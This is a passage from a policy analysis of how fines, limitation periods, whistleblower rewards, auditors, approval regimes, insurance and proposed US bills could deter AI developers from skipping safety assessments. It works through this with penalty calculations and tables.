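The table applies the earlier formula to California's $1 million cap and to a cap of 3% of turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in turnover. As before, the developer gains $50 million and discounts future losses at 15% a year.

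| Detection rate per year | Limitation period | Present value of a $1 penalty | Penalty needed | Largest gain that $1 million offsets | Largest gain that $1.5 billion offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 9 cents | $565 million | $88,000 | $133 million |
| 30% | 1 year | 24 cents | $207 million | $242,000 | $362 million |
| 10% | 5 years | 29 cents | $175 million | $285,000 | $428 million |
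| 30% | 5 years | 60 cents | $84 million | $596,000 | $895 million |

If California's one-year limitations period runs from the violation, extending it to five years would deter violations slightly more than tripling the detection rate would. It is also far cheaper.

Neither change rescues the $1 million cap, which leaves the developer $49 million ahead even with certain, immediate detection.

A fine at the $1.5 billion cap deters the violation if each dollar of penalty counts for at least 3.3 cents in the developer's decision. With a five-year limit, a detection rate of about 1% a year is enough. But regulators usually reserve the maximum fine for the worst cases. If the developer expects a fine of $150 million, each dollar has to count for at least 33 cents, so a detection rate of 10% a year is too low, but 30% is enough.

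A detection rate of 30% would be hard to reach. If rewards raised the 10% rate by 46%, as the health care comparison suggests, and leniency raised it by another 60%, as Miller estimated for cartels, it would reach about 23%. Even this figure assumes that the two effects multiply and carry over to AI companies. Inspectors with access to internal records would have to raise the rate from there to 30%.

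### Could a company and its employees race to report?

The discount for companies that report themselves should shrink as detection improves. With a five-year limit, the discount has to be at least 71% if the detection rate is 10%, but only 40% if the rate is 30%.

Suppose the authority lowers the full penalty from $175 million to $84 million because detection has improved, but keeps the 71% discount. A developer could skip the assessment, report the violation immediately, pay $24 million and keep $26 million of its gain. With a 40% discount, it would pay $50 million and gain nothing.

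Rewards for informants can make a modest discount on fines enough to persuade a developer to report itself. Suppose five employees know about the skipped assessment, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is 41%, so a developer that could halve its fine by reporting itself would still expect to pay less by staying silent. If a reward raises each employee's chance to 20%, the combined chance rises to 67%, and the developer would expect to pay less by reporting, as long as it does so before any employee does.

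Employees also have a reason to report quickly. If the authority rewards only new information, an employee who waits for the fine to grow risks getting nothing, because the company may confess first.

Rewards also raise the amount a company would have to pay witnesses to stay silent. If any of four employees could earn 30% of the fine by reporting first, matching that reward for all four would cost the company 120% of the fine. Paying for their silence would be illegal, but it could still tempt a company with only one or two witnesses.

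The race to report first can hurt an employee who warns managers before going to the regulator. The company could use the warning to report itself and get the discount, leaving the employee with nothing, so employees have a good reason to bypass their managers. The SEC's rules address this by treating whistleblowers who come to the agency within 120 days of an internal report as if they had come on the day of that report. An AI reward program would need a similar rule.

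### What does competition change?

The $50 million gain depends on what other developers do. A developer that skips the assessment reaches the market first if the others all run it, and avoids coming last if they all skip it.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models an AI development race with a government, 50 private auditors and 50 AI companies. Companies compete in pairs for a prize. A safe company pays a small cost for precautions, while an unsafe one works faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out its winnings. An auditor who catches an unsafe company forces it to slow down.

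In one scenario, a company that wins at the safe speed earns 100 units per period and precautions cost 1. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast and has a 60% chance of disaster. Good auditors catch 60% of unsafe companies and slow those they catch to half the safe speed.

| Company's choice | No auditing, safe rival | No auditing, unsafe rival | Good auditing, safe rival | Good auditing, unsafe rival |
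|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 | 44 | 25 |

*Average earnings per period, calculated from the model's assumptions and leaving out a small short-term income. An unsafe winner's earnings include its speed advantage, as the paper's thresholds for safe behavior require.*

Two safe companies each win half the time, so each earns an average of 50 minus a safety cost of 1, or 49. An unsafe company always beats a safe one and would earn 150, but it avoids disaster only 40% of the time, so it earns 60 on average. Without auditing, each company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 30 instead of 49. With good auditing, each company earns more by being safe, whatever its rival does.

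Auditors don't need to catch as many unsafe companies to deter violations if the penalties are harsher. Consider a company that is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival. If auditors could shut the unsafe companies they catch out of the race, catching 25% would be enough to make safety the better choice. They would have to catch 42% if they could only slow those companies to half the speed of a safe company, and 66% if they could only slow them to the same speed as a safe company. Bova and colleagues doubt that a government could shut out a powerful company, and point out that Microsoft kept its markets after its antitrust cases.

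Much of the paper is about how to pay auditors when the government can't tell good ones from bad ones. Good auditing costs more, so auditors need a reason to provide it. A bounty for each unsafe company they catch doesn't give them a lasting one, because companies behave safely when they see a good auditor, who then catches nobody and loses money. Auditors stop investing in good auditing, and companies go back to skipping precautions.

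Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from any who miss an unsafe company. If good auditing costs 1 unit more than bad auditing and the payment is 1.2, a good auditor with safe clients ends up 0.2 ahead, while a bad one who misses an unsafe company loses the payment. But the government has to discover the missed violations by other means, so it still needs its own investigators.

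The model fits frontier AI only loosely. *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024), the published version, reports that auditors' incentives have weaker effects when the market has about ten AI companies instead of 50. Companies in the model learn by copying successful rivals over many rounds, whereas a frontier developer makes a few large decisions and plans ahead. The model's companies can also see how good their auditor is before they choose. The 2025 model of audit silence described earlier is more realistic on this point, because its companies have to infer an authority's capacity from how often it audits.

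### What can't a penalty do?

A fine changes what a company wants to do, so it has no effect on a danger that the company doesn't recognize. A developer can run every test it promised and still release a model with a flaw that nobody thought to test for.

Fines also stop deterring violations when the potential gain is large enough. Suppose a developer expects the first company with some new capability to gain $1 trillion, and thinks that skipping its safety tests would raise its chance of being first by one percentage point. Skipping the tests is then worth $10 billion to the developer. At a detection rate of 10% with a five-year limit, the penalty would have to be $35 billion, which is 70% of turnover for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. A developer that expects such a large gain may also expect to be too important to punish by the time anyone finds out.

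For a catastrophe, even a well-designed fine comes too late if the authorities discover the violation after the harm.

### Should developers need approval in advance?

Under approval regulation, a company can't sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. The United States adopted this approach for drugs after a liquid medicine sold in 1937 killed more than 100 people. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and its manufacturer had tested it for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity.

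*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval process for AI based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A company would need permission before starting any training run above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met them. The regulator would then check the results and set conditions for the model's use.

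Requiring approval before release removes most of the gain from skipping a test. A developer can't get approval without a test result, so skipping the test delays the release instead of speeding it up. The regulator doesn't have to discover that a test was skipped, because the developer has to submit the result. A developer could still fake a result or use an unapproved model internally, and deterring either would still depend on detection.

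The harder problem is deciding what to require. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that regulators would need a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments to test each one, and neither exists yet. Regulators could begin by requiring the assessments that developers already promise in their safety frameworks. This would make those promises much harder to break, though it wouldn't prove that a model is safe.

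Delay is expensive too. If each week of waiting costs a developer $50 million, a 90-day review costs it about $640 million. The review would have to lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by about 0.6 percentage points to justify that cost. The cost to society is probably smaller, because competitors pick up some of the sales the developer loses. Reviewing the model during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, would shorten the wait.

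### When should the authorities be able to stop a model?

A stop order leaves developers free to act until the authorities see a danger. It also works as a punishment. If a stop costs a developer $50 million a week, a four-week stop costs $200 million, more than the $175 million penalty needed for deterrence at a 10% detection rate.

The US government already has some power of this kind. In his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, Representative Ted Lieu says the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. California is asking a court for an order against OpenAI under much older state law.

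Stop orders can prevent harm that fines can only punish afterward, but they depend just as much on good information. Officials can stop only what they know about, and a mistaken order could cost an innocent company hundreds of millions of dollars. A short temporary order with a quick court hearing would limit that cost. Compliance with an order against internal use is also hard to verify, so the order would need to give inspectors access to the company's systems.

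### Could insurers and bounty hunters do the work?

Compulsory insurance, one of Shavell's remedies for companies with few assets, would make the insurer a second inspector if it charged developers more for skipping tests. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to base them on. They would probably cover ordinary accidents but exclude the disasters that matter most.

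US nuclear law is a partial model for deterring AI developers. Reactor operators carry private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents at any operator's plant, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry also set up its own body to promote safety standards. A similar pool of AI developers could cover larger losses than one insurer would accept, though it still couldn't pay for a global catastrophe.

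In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could have been far worse. These damages would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe.

Suppose a careless practice has one chance in 1,000 of causing a $10 million accident and one in a million of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The risk of disaster adds $10 million to the expected harm. To make the developer pay for that risk through damages for the smaller accidents, courts would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages for each one.

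American courts would be unlikely to do so under current law. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation are constitutional, which would mean a limit of about $90 million here. Judges would also have to estimate the odds of a disaster that never happened. Legislators could help by setting a separate penalty for near misses, with the amount depending on what kind of control failed.

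Near-miss damages are suitable for break-ins like the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim could sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a draft House bill that would make such lawsuits easier. Neither the damages nor the bill would apply to a skipped test that injures nobody, because there would be no plaintiff.

Fine-insured bounties, an idea associated with the economist Robin Hanson, can work even when a violation has harmed no one. The law sets a large fine, requires every developer to carry insurance that will pay it, and gives the money to whoever proves a violation. The insurance covers the fine if the developer can't pay. The bounty gives many people a reason to look for violations, and the insurer has a reason to demand that its client follow the rules because it would lose money on a violation.

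An insurer could keep inspecting companies after they comply, because it still collects premiums and has to pay if a client gets caught. The auditors whose payments the government can take back have a similar incentive. Bova and colleagues' result about bounties may therefore not apply to insurers, since bounty hunters lose interest once companies comply and there is nothing left to earn.

The insurer's incentive is weaker than it looks, because it loses money only if somebody else proves the violation. An insurer that finds a skipped test might prefer to raise the premium and keep quiet. Outside bounty hunters can't see internal test logs, so most bounties would go to employees, which creates the same risk of staged violations as a fixed award. Current law is also an obstacle because California doesn't let insurers cover willful wrongdoing.

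### Do evaluators inside the companies raise detection?

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to what its employees have. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic compared the six to examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

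OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

People with this access could notice a gap in a testing log that no outsider would see. But a discovery raises the detection probability only if a sanction can follow. Suppose the evaluators would find 30% of skipped tests each year and publish enough about half of them for the authorities to act. The detection rate would rise from 10% to 25%, and the penalty needed for deterrence would fall from $175 million to about $93 million. If the authorities could act on just a tenth of the discoveries, the penalty would fall only to $143 million.

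Redactions and delays could therefore undo much of the benefit. If evaluators found a skipped test after eight months and publication took another three, California's attorney general might have one month left to sue.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence and power. Bank examiners work for the government, a bank can't send them away, and they report to an authority that can punish it. METR has access because Anthropic chose to grant it. A coalition of advocacy groups, including ARI (2026), argued in a September letter to Senate leaders that under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to disclose, and called for mandatory independent audits. OpenAI supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

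A trial could show whether embedded evaluators find violations. A few people at the company would plant 20 false gaps in its testing records, without telling the evaluators where, and count how many the evaluators reported. If they found only two, their presence should give the public little reassurance. A clean report would mean much more if they had found 15.

### How do the proposals in Congress compare?

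Congress has several proposals for a federal law. They differ in what they would do about a skipped assessment.

| Proposal | Who would check | Main sanction or control | Likely effect on a skipped assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schatz–Warner bill | A new AI Safety Board | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | Strong if the violation counts as continuing, negligible if it lasts one day |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | At least $1 million per day | Strongest when a company openly releases an untested model |
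| FRONTIER Act | Yearly auditor, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Verifiers can lose their license for missing serious failures | Raises the chance of discovery |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a license | Court order to block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Little, unless the danger is imminent |
| Senate negotiations | Still in dispute in September | Government could block a release | Could prevent the release if officials know about the gap |

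The Schatz–Warner bill would place its board in the Commerce Department and let it set enforceable standards, according to Mills. The bill's effect depends on how long a skipped assessment counts as a violation. If it counts for one day, the maximum penalty is $250,000, even less than in California.

If the violation continues until the developer runs the test, the penalty grows by $91 million a year. At a 10% detection rate with a five-year limit, the expected penalty is worth about $52 million on the day of the violation, just enough to cancel the $50 million gain. At a 30% rate it is worth about $89 million. A growing penalty also removes much of the benefit of hiding a violation. A violation hidden for four years would cost $365 million, worth about $200 million on the day it began, compared with about $80 million for one discovered after a year.

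The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, introduced in September 2025, would require federal testing of the most advanced models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that don't comply (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Anyone can see when a company releases a model publicly, so detection would be nearly certain in those cases. But a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover takes in $137 million a day, so a model that raised its sales by 1% would bring in more than the minimum fine. The fine would have to be well above the minimum to deter such a developer.

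The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House, would do more to detect violations. An independent auditor would check compliance every year. As in California, large developers would have to follow their own safety frameworks, but a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, making it harder to escape the law by promising little.

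The bill covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue over three years if they spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time. It would therefore apply to some research companies too small for the state penalties. Its definition of a critical safety incident also includes any theft of model weights and any loss of control, even if nobody gets hurt.

For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the bill adds licensed verification organizations. A verifier would lose its license if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This closely resembles the payment scheme Bova and colleagues recommend, since the verifier keeps its business as long as it doesn't miss a serious failure. It has the same weakness, because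 the government would still have to learn about the failures the verifier missed.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would require no license for evaluators. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In September, Senate negotiators were considering letting the government block a release first, after which the company could challenge the decision in court, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

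This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's draft would presumably let a developer keep selling the model while officials gathered proof, whereas the Senate approach would give the developer a strong reason to produce its test results quickly.

Both proposals would override some state laws. Losing SB 53's $1 million penalty would hardly weaken deterrence, but losing California's older consumer protection and nuisance laws could, because the state is using them against OpenAI. Anthropic has said it will rewrite its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

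Other members of Congress want either less regulation or much more. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that relies on disclosure and that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligent AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban would make detection more important, since a company that broke it would have a strong reason to work in secret. All of these bills will lapse in January if Congress hasn't passed them.

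### What is the case against heavier enforcement?

Good enforcement needs skilled people. An office of 50 specialists, each costing $500,000 a year, would cost $25 million a year, or $2.5 million for each of ten developers. The companies could easily afford that. The scarcity of specialists is a stronger objection than their cost, because some of those the government hired would otherwise be making models safer inside the companies.

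Heavier enforcement could also slow useful work. Bova and colleagues found that a government regulator with a fixed 60% detection rate deterred more unsafe behavior than private auditors, but punished many more companies whose risks were worth taking. In an illustration with language models, they assumed a disaster risk of around 50% and a fourfold speed advantage from skipping precautions, and concluded that auditing would mainly cause overregulation.

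That conclusion doesn't apply to catastrophes, because the only cost of a disaster in the basic model is the developer's lost prize. When the model also includes harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the technology's benefits, auditing improves welfare considerably. Strict enforcement is therefore much easier to defend for catastrophic risks than for every promise in a safety framework.

Companies might move to avoid strict rules, and the Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive. But moving alone would not exempt a developer from the EU rules, which apply to any company that offers its models in the EU, or from New York's law, which covers models deployed in the state. The developer would also have to give up its customers in those places. It could more easily move its internal testing, which EU and New York authorities would then find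 harder to inspect.

Unclear rules are the most serious problem. Arbel (2026) points out in *Catalytic Regulation* that safety test scores often rise simply because models become more capable, which makes it hard to write a standard that measures safety. He recommends rewarding safe developers with tax credits, government contracts and public awards instead. These rewards could also support enforcement, since a developer that could lose a valuable government contract over a violation has more reason to comply. But a public award won't deter a company that expects to gain $50 million by skipping a test.

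According to Ziosi and colleagues, lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Large fines are safest for duties that are already clear, such as running a named test before release, keeping the records and reporting the results truthfully. For vaguer duties, a regulator could answer developers' questions in writing and promise not to fine a company that followed the answer. This would give developers a reason to ask before they acted, and publishing the answers would gradually make the rules clearer for everyone else.
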